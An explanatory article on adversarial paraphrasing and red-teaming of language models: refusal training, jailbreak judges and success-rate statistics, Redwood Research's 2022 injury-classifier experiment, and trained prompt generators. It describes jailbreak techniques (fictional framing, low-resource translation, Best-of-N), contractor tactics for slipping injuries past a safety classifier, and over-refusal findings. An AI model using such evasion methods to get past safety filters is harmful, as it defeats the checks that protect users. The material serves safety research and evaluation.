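# Adversarial paraphrasing: rewording prompts to elicit harmful text from language models, and training on the results

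## What a paraphrase attack is and how its success is measured

Adversarial paraphrasing is the practice of searching among different wordings of a request for one that makes a language model, or a filter around it, fail. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, piece by piece. Chat assistants run on such models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests, for a threatening letter, say, or for help with a weapon. A model that refuses one wording may still answer another. A prompt that gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse goes by the name of jailbreak, and people who hunt for jailbreaks with the developer's consent, or in the public interest, call the work red-teaming. Developers can turn the wordings they find into training examples, and anyone else who gets hold of them can use them to obtain the harmful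 text. (The name has a second use, for rewording AI-written text until it gets past AI-text detectors, which is what Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, mean by it, and which is a different problem.)

Harmful output includes both toxic text, which is abusive, hateful, threatening or sexually degrading, and practical help with causing harm. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found no consensus on what "harmful" means in the research they surveyed for *Towards Safer Generative Language Models*, so researchers choose their own definition for each experiment.

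### How a model learns to refuse

A model fresh from its first round of training has learned to continue text and has little tendency to refuse anything. To change that, a developer collects harmful requests, pairs each with a refusal, and trains the model further on the pairs. Training on refusals alone would produce a model that refuses everything, so the developer mixes in harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that this training tries to make small as

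L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

The loss is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between safety and helpfulness. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and a scoring rule rewards the acceptable ones.

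That formula has no term for harm. Training uses only the pairs, so any feature of the wording that tends to accompany refusals will help lower the loss. Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless phrases, but the request containing them is paired with a refusal, so the model may come to associate them with refusing. To test this, they had another model, GPT-4o, strip the harmful part out of harmful training requests. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. GPT-4o then reworded the stripped requests in three steps, each further from the original. After training with α = 0.2, a version of Llama 3 refused 71% of the stripped requests, and 71%, 64% and 45% at the three successive steps. Before the training, it had refused about 4% of these harmless requests.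 The last step also dropped details such as the cabinet itself, so part of the decline may come from the change of topic rather than the change of wording.

Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, often because they resemble harmful ones. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) produced a model that would not explain how to blow up a balloon. They attributed much of the problem to the stock apology at the start of most training refusals. When they deleted the apology and kept only the explanation of why the request was bad, the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose from 39% to 71%. Its compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on one set and rose from 2% to 6% on another.

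Other evidence suggests that refusals depend mostly on a request's meaning, at least in two models. In a test reported in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), one model refused 100% of harmful requests, with or without alarming words. The second refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without. Harmless requests full of alarming words drew refusals only 12% of the time. A paraphrase attack can still work if wording matters a little and the attacker makes enough attempts to find where.

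### What a toxicity classifier scores

Many experiments measure harm with a toxicity classifier, a program that gives a piece of text a numerical score. The best-known is Google's Perspective API, which gives scores from 0 to 1 for toxicity in general and for narrower qualities such as insult, profanity, threat and attacks on someone's identity. The experimenter then picks a threshold. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) treated outputs scoring above 0.8 as certainly toxic. They gave toxic prompts to Llama 3.1 8B in its base form and in the version trained to follow instructions. They estimated the highest score to expect at 0.84 for the base version and 0.56 for the trained version, so even the trained version often continued in the tone of the prompt.

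A toxicity score depends on the text alone. Deng and colleagues point out that "I agree with you" is harmless unless it answers an abusive remark. Polite, orderly instructions for hurting someone might well score near zero because they contain no insult. A toxicity classifier therefore suits attacks meant to elicit abusive text, but for attacks meant to elicit forbidden help, somebody has to compare the output with the user's original request.

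Companies run similar classifiers, called guard models, in live products to screen prompts or outputs for harm. A rewording can target the guard model instead of the chat model it protects.

### The loop

Published attacks use quite different methods, but they share a loop. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a chat model never to give out pancake recipes.

1. The attacker starts from a seed request P: "Tell me how to make pancakes."
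2. A rewriter applies a transformation T and produces T(P). The rewriter may be a person, a set of rules, or an attacker model, which is a language model that writes or rewrites the prompts.
3. The target model M, the model under attack, responds: R = M(T(P)).
4. A judge decides whether R counts as harmful, given P. The judge may be a person, a classifier or another language model.
5. The attacker selects the rewordings that succeeded or came close, and the next round starts from those.
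6. Optionally, the developer trains M on the successful rewordings.

The notation follows Xu, Hu and colleagues' *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences. They write the judge as a function of the response R and the original request P. They deliberately leave out the transformed prompt T(P), because the transformation may alter the prompt so much that nobody could read the attacker's intent from it.

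Giving the judge T(P) instead of P would make it count some failed attacks as successes and miss some successful ones. If the rewriter turns the seed into "What is the history of pancakes?" and the model answers, a judge with only T(P) would score this as full compliance, even though the attacker got no recipe. If the rewriter asks for a short story about a grandmother in her kitchen, and the story contains every quantity and cooking time, the same judge could pass it as ordinary fiction.

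### Three kinds of rewording

A plain paraphrase, such as "What are the steps for making pancakes?", keeps the meaning of the original request. A framed request puts the same demand inside a setting or behind a pretext, like the grandmother story or a claim that the recipe is for a food safety inspection. A changed request asks for something else, like the history of pancakes. Semantic drift occurs when a rewording that was supposed to preserve the meaning changes it.

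It can be hard to tell whether a rewording only reframes a request or changes the request itself. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) offers a usable rule. The rule is to ignore who is asking, the setting and the claimed motive, since attacks routinely alter these, and to compare the action or information requested and its outcome. Requests can share a topic and still differ. For example, asking how to prevent a harm is a different request from asking how to cause it. By this rule, the grandmother story is still a request for a recipe as long as a reader could use the result as one.

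Plain paraphrases can work without any pretext. *Semantic smoothing* is a defence that rewrites each incoming prompt several times, keeping its meaning, and takes a vote over the model's responses. The rewriting is meant to break any trick in the prompt. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested this defence and found that attack success rose slightly, by 2.67 percentage points to 16% of 1,200 conversations. The paper suggests that a rewrite sometimes produces wording that the model's training had not taught it to refuse.

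Attacks that reframe a request seem to succeed more often than attacks that only rephrase it. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three small models, using the same 50 harmful requests for each. A language model judged that an attack framing the request with persuasion techniques succeeded in 52.7% of the 150 combinations of request and model. Repeated rephrasing succeeded in about 23%, although it had up to 25 responses per request and persuasion had five.

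### When a changed request counts as a success

A rewriter that drifts far enough from the original request will always get an answer, because the request becomes harmless. Whether that inflates the measured success rate depends on how responses are judged. The crudest method searches the response for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts the attack as successful if there are none. Davis and colleagues describe a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model instead warned parents to keep detergent out of reach, but this was counted as a jailbreak because the warning contained no refusal phrase.

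The phrase check can greatly overstate an attack's success. One of the eight attacks in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, and translates the response back. It succeeded 96.0% of the time by the phrase check, the highest rate of the eight, but only 2.7% of the time by their language-model judge, the lowest. The judge follows StrongREJECT, a published scoring guide that gives zero to any refusal and otherwise rates how specific and convincing the answer is. A combined score above half counts as success. Of the 50 final responses they examined from one model, 31 merely translated the request back into English, apparently because the model took translation to be the task.

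The selection step makes this worse. If the judge counts off-topic answers as successes, the attacker keeps the rewordings that produced them and builds the next round on those. The measured success rate then rises as the search moves towards prompts that are easy to answer because they no longer ask for anything harmful.

Better judges help only to a limited extent, because the measured success of an attack can vary widely with the language model that judges it. Davis and colleagues kept the judging instructions fixed and changed only the model, and the reported success of one attack ranged from 6% to 88%. They ran the attacks anew for each judge, so some of the gap may come from differences between runs. Their own method tests whether the attacker's request can be reconstructed from the response. A language model sees only the response and writes the request that it would answer. A second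 step generates five decoy requests that resemble the original, and a third compares the reconstruction with each decoy to determine which, if either, matches what the attacker wanted. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons. This method reduced the spread between judges from 82 percentage points to 12, but it misses many real successes, particularly when the response has too little detail to reconstruct a request from.

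Studies differ on how well automated judges match human labels. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested four judges on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful ones, though about 16% of the responses it flagged were harmless, and it agreed with the human labels 90% of the time. The other three judges, all general language models, mostly raised fewer false alarms but caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which draws on 6,642 human labels, reports that the same classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% on some outputs and that its four judges together did only slightly better than chance. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the labellers in the second study saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This filtering removed the easy refusals and left the doubtful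 cases, which a search also tends to select.

A judge can even create a difference between two equally safe models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, work out the expected result for a single attempt. If the true success rate is a, the judge catches a share c of real successes, and it wrongly flags a share f of failures, then the reported rate will on average be

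c × a + f × (1 − a)

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still produce different attack success rates for them when the true rate is 50% for both. For example, it might detect 90% of the successful attacks on the first model and wrongly flag 30% of the failed ones, but detect 76% and wrongly flag 16% on the second. It would be right 80% of the time on both models, but the measured success rate would be 60% for the first and 46% for the second.

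### Repeated attempts

Researchers usually summarize an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which at least one allowed attempt succeeds. Chouldechova and colleagues note that this name is misleading because the rate counts requests rather than individual attacks. An attack that fails 99 times and works once on each request has a success rate of 100%.

So the number of attempts matters enormously. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K, and at least one succeeds with probability

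1 − (1 − p)^K

With p at 5%, twenty attempts give 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The rewordings are no better than they were at the first attempt.

However, the average of p isn't enough to predict the success rate after repeated attempts. Suppose half the requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the other half have none. The average is still 5%, but after twenty attempts the expected success rate is 88% for the vulnerable half and zero for the other half, or 44% overall.

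| Attempts per request | Every request at 5% | Half at 10%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

Real requests vary in roughly this way. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) examined repeated attempts on leading models with 159 harmful prompts from a standard collection. The chance of success on a single attempt varied widely between prompts and was tiny for some of them. For each prompt, the chance of at least one success rose quickly with more attempts, but the average across prompts rose more slowly because of the hard ones. Llama 3 8B was an exception, because every prompt eventually worked on it.

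The formula assumes that attempts are independent, which isn't true of a rewriter that learns from its failures. It still explains why success rates based on different numbers of attempts aren't comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and a rival 31%, but the first had 392 responses per request to choose from and the second had one. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues on the model Vicuna, repeated rephrasing beat a fixed science-fiction frame by 64% to 32%. When they cut the rephrasing from five parallel searches to one and gave the frame five responses instead of one, the frame won by 66% to 16%. Because they changed the number of searches as well as the number of responses, the reversal can't be attributed to attempts alone.

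A paraphrase attack can appear to work by chance, because a chat model normally picks its words with some randomness, and the same prompt can draw a refusal one time and an answer the next. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 in their original wording, 100 times each, at an ordinary setting for randomness. Their language-model judge found at least one success for half of the requests, and an informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. Chouldechova and colleagues got 83% on another set of requests, with 50 tries each and the randomness turned up high, though by their own account many of those requests were hardly harmful. An experimenter who tries fifty rewordings should therefore also try the original fifty times, and attribute only the difference in success to the paraphrasing.

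False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in a hundred, then after a hundred attempts per request it will have flagged at least one response for 63% of requests, even if the model never produced anything harmful. *Best-of-N*, an attack that resubmits a request with random changes to its characters, can make up to 10,000 attempts per request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, on one small model, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest once the rates were corrected for the judge's mistakes.

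### Training on the finds

Adversarial training means finding inputs on which a model fails and training it to respond to them correctly. The developer pairs each paraphrase T(P) that elicited harmful text with a refusal and adds the pair to the training data. The developer should then run the search again, because a model that has learned to refuse earlier wordings may fail on new ones.

When a developer trains a model on the results, the judge's errors affect the model. If the judge misses a successful attack, the training data lacks that example. If the judge passes a paraphrase that changed the request, the harm is more direct, because the developer trains the model to refuse a harmless question, such as one about the history of pancakes. Even with a perfect judge, framed requests contain a lot of innocent wording, such as mentions of stories, grandmothers and inspections, and the model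 can learn to refuse requests with that wording too, through the mechanism that Xue and colleagues describe.

One way to reduce refusals of ordinary questions is to also train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part from requests and paired what remained with helpful answers. When they used 248 of these pairs in place of about 22,000 general-purpose examples, their Llama 3 model refused 21% of a set of ordinary questions instead of 57%, but attack success on one set of harmful requests rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. They measured both by searching for refusal phrases, so the attack success rate may include useless answers. A model that refuses everything would score zero on attack success. Retrained models therefore need testing on harmless requests as well as new attacks.

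## Redwood Research's injury classifier: paraphrases as training data, 2022

In 2022 Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, applied this cycle of attack, labelling and retraining to a classifier meant to keep injuries out of computer-written stories. One of the attacks used paraphrases written by GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. The lab was interested in failures so serious that even one would be too many, and *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used fictional injuries as a harmless stand-in for them. The researchers hoped to build a system that could continue any story without ever injuring a character.

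### The task

The system used a generator, a version of the language model GPT-Neo fine-tuned on fan fiction, to read three sentences of a story and write a fourth. A classifier then read all four and estimated the probability that the last sentence introduced an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the sentence and generated another, up to 100 times. Redwood trained only the classifier against attacks.

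An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it had to happen to a living person or animal. Illness and death counted. So did a sentence revealing that a known injury was worse than the reader would have expected. Edge cases filled an eight-page document. According to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, wounds to vampires counted but wounds to zombies and skeletons did not. (Alex Rider is in the title because the team had trained the generator on only the start of an alphabetical archive, where stories about him dominate.)

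No existing program could apply this definition reliably, so people labelled all the data. In the loop described earlier, the seed P is now a snippet (the three sentences plus the fourth), and the target M is the classifier. An attack succeeds when the classifier gives a reworded snippet a low score but a human judge still finds an injury in it. An attacker trying to get harmful text past a guard model faces the same problem.

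The team trained the first version of the classifier, the baseline, on 166,210 labelled snippets, about 10% of them injurious. Only 2.4% of ordinary snippets contained an injury, so the team searched for snippets likely to contain one, such as those with "sliced" near a word for a weapon and away from any word for food. They treated "unsure" labels as injurious because they wanted a cautious classifier.

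### Three rounds of attack

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets from scratch on a web page that showed them the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if it scored below 5% and they believed it contained an injury. The round added 1,492 snippets to the training data, but labellers found an injury in only 46% of them.

GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' snippets in the second round, which added 12,514 more.

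For the third round, Redwood gave the contractors existing injurious snippets and a tool for rewriting them. Clicking on a word opened a menu of plausible substitutes from another language model, sorted by how much each would lower the classifier's score. The tool also highlighted the words that most affected the score. In one session that Ziegler and colleagues document, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.002 in 23 minutes. Most of the large drops came from the suggested substitutions, and some manual edits in between pushed the score back up. This round added 4,904 rewrites.

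Surge AI, which supplied many of the contractors, reports that euphemisms and double negatives failed against the classifier. Two tactics that worked were misdirection and poetic description. With misdirection, the writer says that a character must press a button in time to avoid an injury, then says only that time ran out. With poetic description, blood becomes "wine-colored wetness". In both cases, the reader has to infer that the injury happened.

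After each round, Redwood trained a new classifier on everything collected so far.

| Classifier | New attack data in its training set | Share labelled injurious |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | none | – |
| + manual | 1,492 snippets by contractors | 46% |
| + paraphrases | 12,514 paraphrases by GPT-3 | 21% |
| + tool-assisted | 4,904 rewrites made with the tool | 62% |

To make the comparison fair, the team kept the training set at 166,210 snippets by randomly removing one original snippet for each attack snippet they added. The final classifier's training data included 18,910 attack snippets, about 11% of the total. The team also updated the classifier once partway through each of the first and third rounds, so that the contractors had to attack a stronger version.

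### The paraphrase step

The procedure for producing paraphrases was as follows.

1. Take a snippet that a contractor wrote in the first round.
2. Ask GPT-3 to rewrite it. The prompt contains four worked examples and an instruction to change the names and details, keep the key events and the number of sentences, and preserve any implication of injury in the last sentence.
3. Run the classifier on the result, and discard the paraphrase if the classifier already flags it as injurious.
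4. Continue until the snippet has between 5 and 10 paraphrases that the classifier passes.
5. Have people label the survivors, and train on all of them, both injurious and harmless.

The paraphrases are loose. In one worked example, two shootings described in flat, repetitive sentences become a scene with one man behind a car and another in a front yard. The classifier only had to detect injuries, so a rewording could change everything else and still be useful. This freedom made the training data more varied, but it also made GPT-3 more likely to leave out the injury.

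The method was attractive because it took little human time. Ziegler told Filan (2022) in *17*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, that people can check whether a snippet contains an injury much faster than they can write one that does. The 21% of paraphrases that contained an injury supplied about 2,600 snippets, nearly four times the 690 or so from the first round, but people also had to read and label about 9,900 harmless ones.

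### Why the filter selects paraphrases that lost the injury

The share of injurious paraphrases could be low even if GPT-3 paraphrased well, because the classifier filtered out most of the injurious ones. Suppose GPT-3 writes 100 paraphrases of injurious snippets, and 80 keep the injury while 20 lose it through semantic drift. If a fairly good classifier passes 10% of the injurious paraphrases and 90% of the harmless ones, it will pass 8 of the 80 and 18 of the 20. Only 8 of the 26 paraphrases kept, or 31%, will be injurious, compared with 80% of those GPT-3 wrote.

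In general, if a share k of the paraphrases keep the injury, and the classifier passes a share m of those and a share h of the harmless ones, then the injurious share of what remains is

k × m / (k × m + (1 − k) × h)

A better classifier has a lower m, which makes the remaining paraphrases worse as attack data. In the following figures, k stays at 80% and h at 90%.

| Injurious paraphrases that the classifier passes | Injurious share of those kept |
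|---|---|
| 50% | 69% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 4% |

The paraphraser's quality is the same in every row. As adversarial training improves the classifier, an attack that relies on this kind of selection will produce a growing share of paraphrases whose meaning has drifted.

The quota of 5 to 10 paraphrases per snippet adds to the effect. If the classifier catches every faithful rewording of a snippet, sampling continues until paraphrases that have drifted from the original meaning fill the quota. An alternative would be to sample a fixed number of paraphrases per snippet and accept that some snippets yield none that the classifier misses.

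GPT-3's rate of drift can't be calculated from the 21%. Labellers had found injuries in fewer than half of the contractors' own snippets, so some of the harmless paraphrases may be accurate rewordings of harmless snippets.

Paraphrases that have drifted from the original meaning do little harm to a classifier's training if people label them. They may even help the classifier learn to tell injurious sentences from closely related harmless ones. If Redwood had skipped the labels and assumed that every paraphrase of an injurious snippet was also injurious, it would have been wrong about up to 79% of the paraphrases in its data, and training on those wrong labels would have taught the classifier to flag harmless text. Anyone who trains a safety filter on rewritten text, as several developers later did, faces the same problem.

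Having another model do the labelling would be cheaper, but Ziegler pointed out to Filan that a model able to spot the injuries the classifier missed should replace the classifier. Ziegler and colleagues used a similar argument against training a language model as the attacker, since they could not count on it to identify injuries better than their best classifier. Filan objected that such an attacker could still help, because people would label what it found, giving the classifier new information. Ziegler agreed that the argument had been "a little bit overstated". He thought an attacker model could direct people to doubtful cases, but did not expect it to produce failures reliably if it started with the same knowledge as the classifier.

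Redwood tried using a language model as an attacker. They trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the model for writing snippets on which the two strongly disagreed. Often they disagreed because one classifier had wrongly flagged a harmless snippet, which didn't help find missed injuries. The attacker also showed signs of mode collapse (converging on a few near-identical outputs). Ziegler and colleagues mention this attempt only briefly and collected no rigorous data on it.

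### Did the attacks become harder?

Redwood measured robustness by timing how long contractors took to find new failures. In the main test, contractors used the tool, and each day they each attacked a randomly assigned classifier without knowing which one it was. Other contractors checked that the submitted snippets were injurious. A smaller test compared attacks with and without the tool. The figures are average minutes per successful attack, with 95% confidence intervals.

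| | Baseline | Final classifier |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors took to beat the classifier in both conditions, but a contractor could still beat the final version in less than half an hour.

Attackers using the tool took longer per success against each successive classifier, including the two trained without tool-assisted rewrites. Training on manual examples and paraphrases therefore gave some protection against a different method of attack. The paraphrases' contribution is harder to determine because Redwood never trained a classifier on paraphrases without the manual examples.

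The final classifier also caught most of the rewrites that had got past earlier classifiers. Rewrites that got past the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones. This suggests that most of its remaining faults were already present in the earlier classifiers.

The rewrites that still evaded detection seemed milder. One researcher rated the severity of ten successful rewrites per classifier, without knowing which classifier each had evaded, and the average was somewhat lower for the later classifiers. In these samples, the most severe rewrite that evaded the baseline revealed that a character had lost a hand, while the most severe one that evaded the final classifier implied a father's death by showing him in the afterlife.

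Two labellers disagreed on 10.2% of adversarial test snippets, compared with 0.4% of ordinary ones. Because of a mix-up with a vendor, labellers of the test data had no "unsure" option, and many borderline snippets were labelled injurious. Some of the final classifier's recorded failures are therefore debatable.

### Ordinary stories

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary data. The team collected 100,033 new snippets without searching for likely injuries, and people judged 2,447 of them injurious. The classifier trained with manual examples missed three of these, while the baseline and the other two classifiers missed two each. With counts this small, even a large improvement could have gone unnoticed.

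The baseline did so well because of its very low threshold. Redwood looked for the strictest threshold that left the quality of the stories almost unchanged, as judged by contractors who compared filtered with unfiltered continuations. For all four classifiers, this meant rejecting any sentence with an estimated chance of injury above about 0.2%. The classifiers flagged about a quarter of harmless snippets at that threshold, but contractors still preferred the filtered text about 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

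This much over-caution is tolerable in stories because almost any scene can continue in many acceptable ways. Ziegler expected it to do more harm on tasks that leave less freedom. Even in stories, the results could be odd. The Astral Codex Ten essay gives sample continuations for a scene with a nuclear bomb, and the only one that passed the filter was an author's note about writing fan fiction for the first time.

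The failure rate of the whole system depends on how many draws the generator needs as well as on how many injuries the classifier misses. If most continuations of a violent scene involve an injury, the generator may need twenty draws before the classifier accepts one, and each draw is another chance for a mistake, even without an attacker. Ziegler and colleagues therefore weighted each snippet by 1/a, where a is the share of continuations of its opening that the classifier accepts. If the classifier accepts one continuation in twenty, the snippet gets a weight of 20. They estimated that an injury would get through in 3.0 of every 100,000 outputs with the baseline and 2.2 with the final classifier. The confidence intervals, 0 to 7.0 and 0 to 5.6, overlap almost entirely.

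### The retrospective

In September 2022, Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted under the username dmz, 2022) that the work had fallen "well short" of its target and that Redwood's original announcement had been too positive. He also reported two discouraging findings.

The final classifier still missed some obvious injuries. With the rewriting tool, a Redwood researcher needed about 40 minutes to write a snippet in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave it a 0.10% chance of being injurious, low enough to pass. The death comes between a gentle romantic scene and a list of patrol equipment. The Astral Codex Ten essay suggests that the abrupt changes of genre gave the classifier other ways to categorize the text. This explanation is a guess, but Redwood had other examples with the same structure that also fooled the classifier.

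The doubled attack times therefore apply to the mostly borderline failures that contractors found. Redwood did not time comparable searches for blatant failures against the baseline, so it is unknown whether training made those harder to find.

The other finding was that the classifier had not fitted its attack data. With the threshold at 50%, it classed more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted rewrites as harmless, although most such rewrites were injurious. (dmz puts the injurious share of the training rewrites at 79%, while the table in the original paper has 62%.) Yet at the strict working threshold, it missed very few injurious snippets in held-out data from the attacks it had trained on. Both results can hold if training raised the scores of these rewrites only slightly. A rise from 0.1% to 1% would make the filter reject a snippet that the classifier still rated as almost certainly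 harmless.

### Learning the signs of an attack

Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier recognizing "telltale signs" of the attacks. Rewrites made with the tool often read strangely, because the contractors had picked words for their effect on the score. One character in the documented session reports "an active survivor" and adds that he "can't hardly process it". A classifier could learn to flag such phrasing without getting better at detecting injuries, and it would then fail as soon as an attacker wrote differently.

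*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding such shortcuts in text classifiers, provides a useful distinction. It defines a data artifact as a label y and an attribute a for which

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

The label is either more common or less common among texts with the attribute than among texts in general. A classifier trained on the data may rely on this artifact, but whether it does must be tested separately.

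Redwood's data contained an artifact of this kind. By the paper's figures, 62% of the tool-assisted rewrites were injurious, against about 13% of the final training set, so any wording that revealed the tool's use was evidence of injury. The gap was much smaller for the paraphrases, at 21% against 13%, so GPT-3's style would have been weaker evidence.

It is less clear whether the classifier relied on the artifact. If it had recognized the rewrites perfectly and learned nothing else about them, it could have lowered its training loss by scoring every one at 62% or higher. It scored nearly all of them below 50%, so it must have recognized them only weakly, if at all. But because the threshold was near 0.2%, even a weak clue could have produced the measured gains.

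The classifier improved against the tool before any tool-assisted rewrites had entered the training data, when it could not yet have learned the tool's quirks. This counts somewhat against the suspicion, but the classifier may still have learned the contractors' habits. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors relied on "a handful of different strategies", which could have recurred from one round to the next. A more direct test would be to use the tool to rewrite harmless sentences in the same odd style. If the classifier flagged these much more often than ordinary harmless sentences, it would be reacting to the style.

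### Which causes the experiment could not separate

The retrospective offers several explanations for the weak results. One is that Redwood gave the contractors the wrong goal. Redwood told them to get the score as low as possible while keeping the snippet injurious, and the easiest way to do that was to write something that barely counted as an injury. As a result, the training data contained few blatant injuries with low scores, which were the failures that mattered most.

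Another is that Redwood updated the classifier too rarely. A contractor who found a tactic that worked could use it many times before the next version appeared. Frequent small updates would soon have stopped each tactic from working and forced the contractors to find others. Ziegler thought that enough rounds would also remove the telltale signs, because only examples that resembled ordinary text would get past the classifier. Later work on GPT-Red, which trains an attacker and its targets together, pursues the same idea.

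Ziegler also blamed the classifier's limited capability. It had 304 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny compared with chat models, and he thought it was not capable enough to learn much from roughly 6,000 adversarial examples. The broad definition of injury made this worse. In Surge AI's example, a model has to understand the situation to recognize what happens when the timer runs out. Otherwise it will miss the injury, however much it has learned about avoiding injuries in general. Ziegler would have preferred a narrow definition for the final test and a broader one in training as a safety margin.

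The experiment can't show which of these explanations is right, because the four classifiers differed only in their attack data. They had the same size and definition of injury, and the contractors' instructions and infrequent updates applied to the whole project. The poor fit to the rewrites could reflect a model that was too small, too few examples, or labels too ambiguous to learn from. The classifier could have missed the exploding eyes because it had never trained on anything similar, or because it couldn't follow such a disjointed passage. Given this uncertainty, Ziegler presented the project as evidence that robustness is hard to achieve "while making lots of mistakes", not as evidence that adversarial training doesn't work.

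A reader of the retrospective, Quintin Pope, tried the exploding-eyes snippet on GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3 answered wrongly when asked directly whether the text contained violence or injury, but it became much more reliable when Pope told it to go through the text step by step. This suggests that the way a model processes a passage can matter as well as its size. But Nate Thomas of Redwood pointed out in reply that the researcher had built the snippet to beat one particular classifier, so another model's success with it is weak evidence of how easily someone could find a snippet that beats that model.

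Redwood did not repeat the experiment with these changes. Ziegler explained that redefining the task and retraining the generator would have meant starting almost from scratch, and the team moved to simpler tasks where a program could check the answers. The lab also spent some time on the theory of relaxed adversarial training, in which the attacker can describe a situation that would cause a failure instead of constructing the actual input. In Shlegeris and Greenblatt's *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, Greenblatt recalls that this work "didn't go anywhere".

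## Explore, Establish, Exploit: training a model to write prompts that elicit toxic text

Redwood doubted that a language model would make a good attacker, partly because no automatic judge could spot injuries better than the classifier under attack. This is less of a problem for attacks that aim for toxic text, because toxicity classifiers already exist and can score any number of responses without human help. A developer can use these scores as a reward to train a language model, the prompt generator, to write prompts that lead to high-scoring responses.

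Such a generator writes its own prompts rather than rewording a seed request, so the prompts have no original meaning to drift from. But only the classifier's score then defines success, so training will reinforce prompts that elicit text the classifier wrongly scores as toxic as readily as prompts that elicit real toxicity.

### One model writes questions for another

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, used Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, on both sides. One prompt made Gopher behave as a chatbot, and another made it write questions for the chatbot. A smaller version of Gopher judged whether each reply was offensive. The team produced questions in four ways:

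1. Gopher simply continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which gave 18,444 successes.
2. The team put five of these questions into Gopher's prompt as examples, favouring those that had drawn offensive replies.
3. They fine-tuned Gopher on the successful questions.
4. They trained the fine-tuned model further by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the more certain the classifier was that the reply was offensive.

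At its most aggressive setting, reinforcement learning produced questions that drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time. However, 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", for example by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. This is mode collapse, in which training makes one kind of question more frequent once it earns a high reward, and the generator tries fewer alternatives. Redwood's attacker also showed signs of mode collapse.

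To limit the collapse, Perez and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the generator's word probabilities have moved from their starting values. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied and as likely to succeed as those written by paid human attackers.

Gopher's questions also revealed faults that people had missed. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most associated with offensive replies, and 37 of them never appeared in an existing set of human attacks. They also traced one offensive joke to 546 copies in Gopher's training data. A developer could delete those copies instead of training the model on another refusal.

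### Building the classifier from the target's own outputs

In *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) objected that earlier work assumed an accurate classifier for unwanted text before the search for prompts began, and that a developer with such a classifier could instead use it to filter the model's training data or outputs. They proposed that the attacker start with only a rough idea of the unwanted behaviour and build a classifier along the way. Their method has three steps.

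1. **Explore.** Sample many outputs from the target model. Convert each into a list of numbers, an embedding, taken from the model's internal activations. Group similar embeddings and draw equally from every group, so that common kinds of output don't crowd out rare ones.
2. **Establish.** Label the sampled outputs, choosing the labels after looking at what the model actually produces. Train five classifiers on the labels.
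3. **Exploit.** Train a prompt generator by reinforcement learning. It writes a batch of prompts, the target completes them, the five classifiers score the completions, and an update makes high-scoring prompts more likely.

In outline, the reward for a prompt x with the completion y is

reward = H(y) + λ × D(x)

H(y) is the harm score, the classifiers' confidence that the completion is harmful. D(x), the diversity term, measures how far the prompt's embedding is from those of the other prompts in the batch. The distance between two embeddings is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero if they point the same way. A generator that fills a batch with one prompt therefore gets no diversity reward. λ sets how much diversity counts relative to harm.

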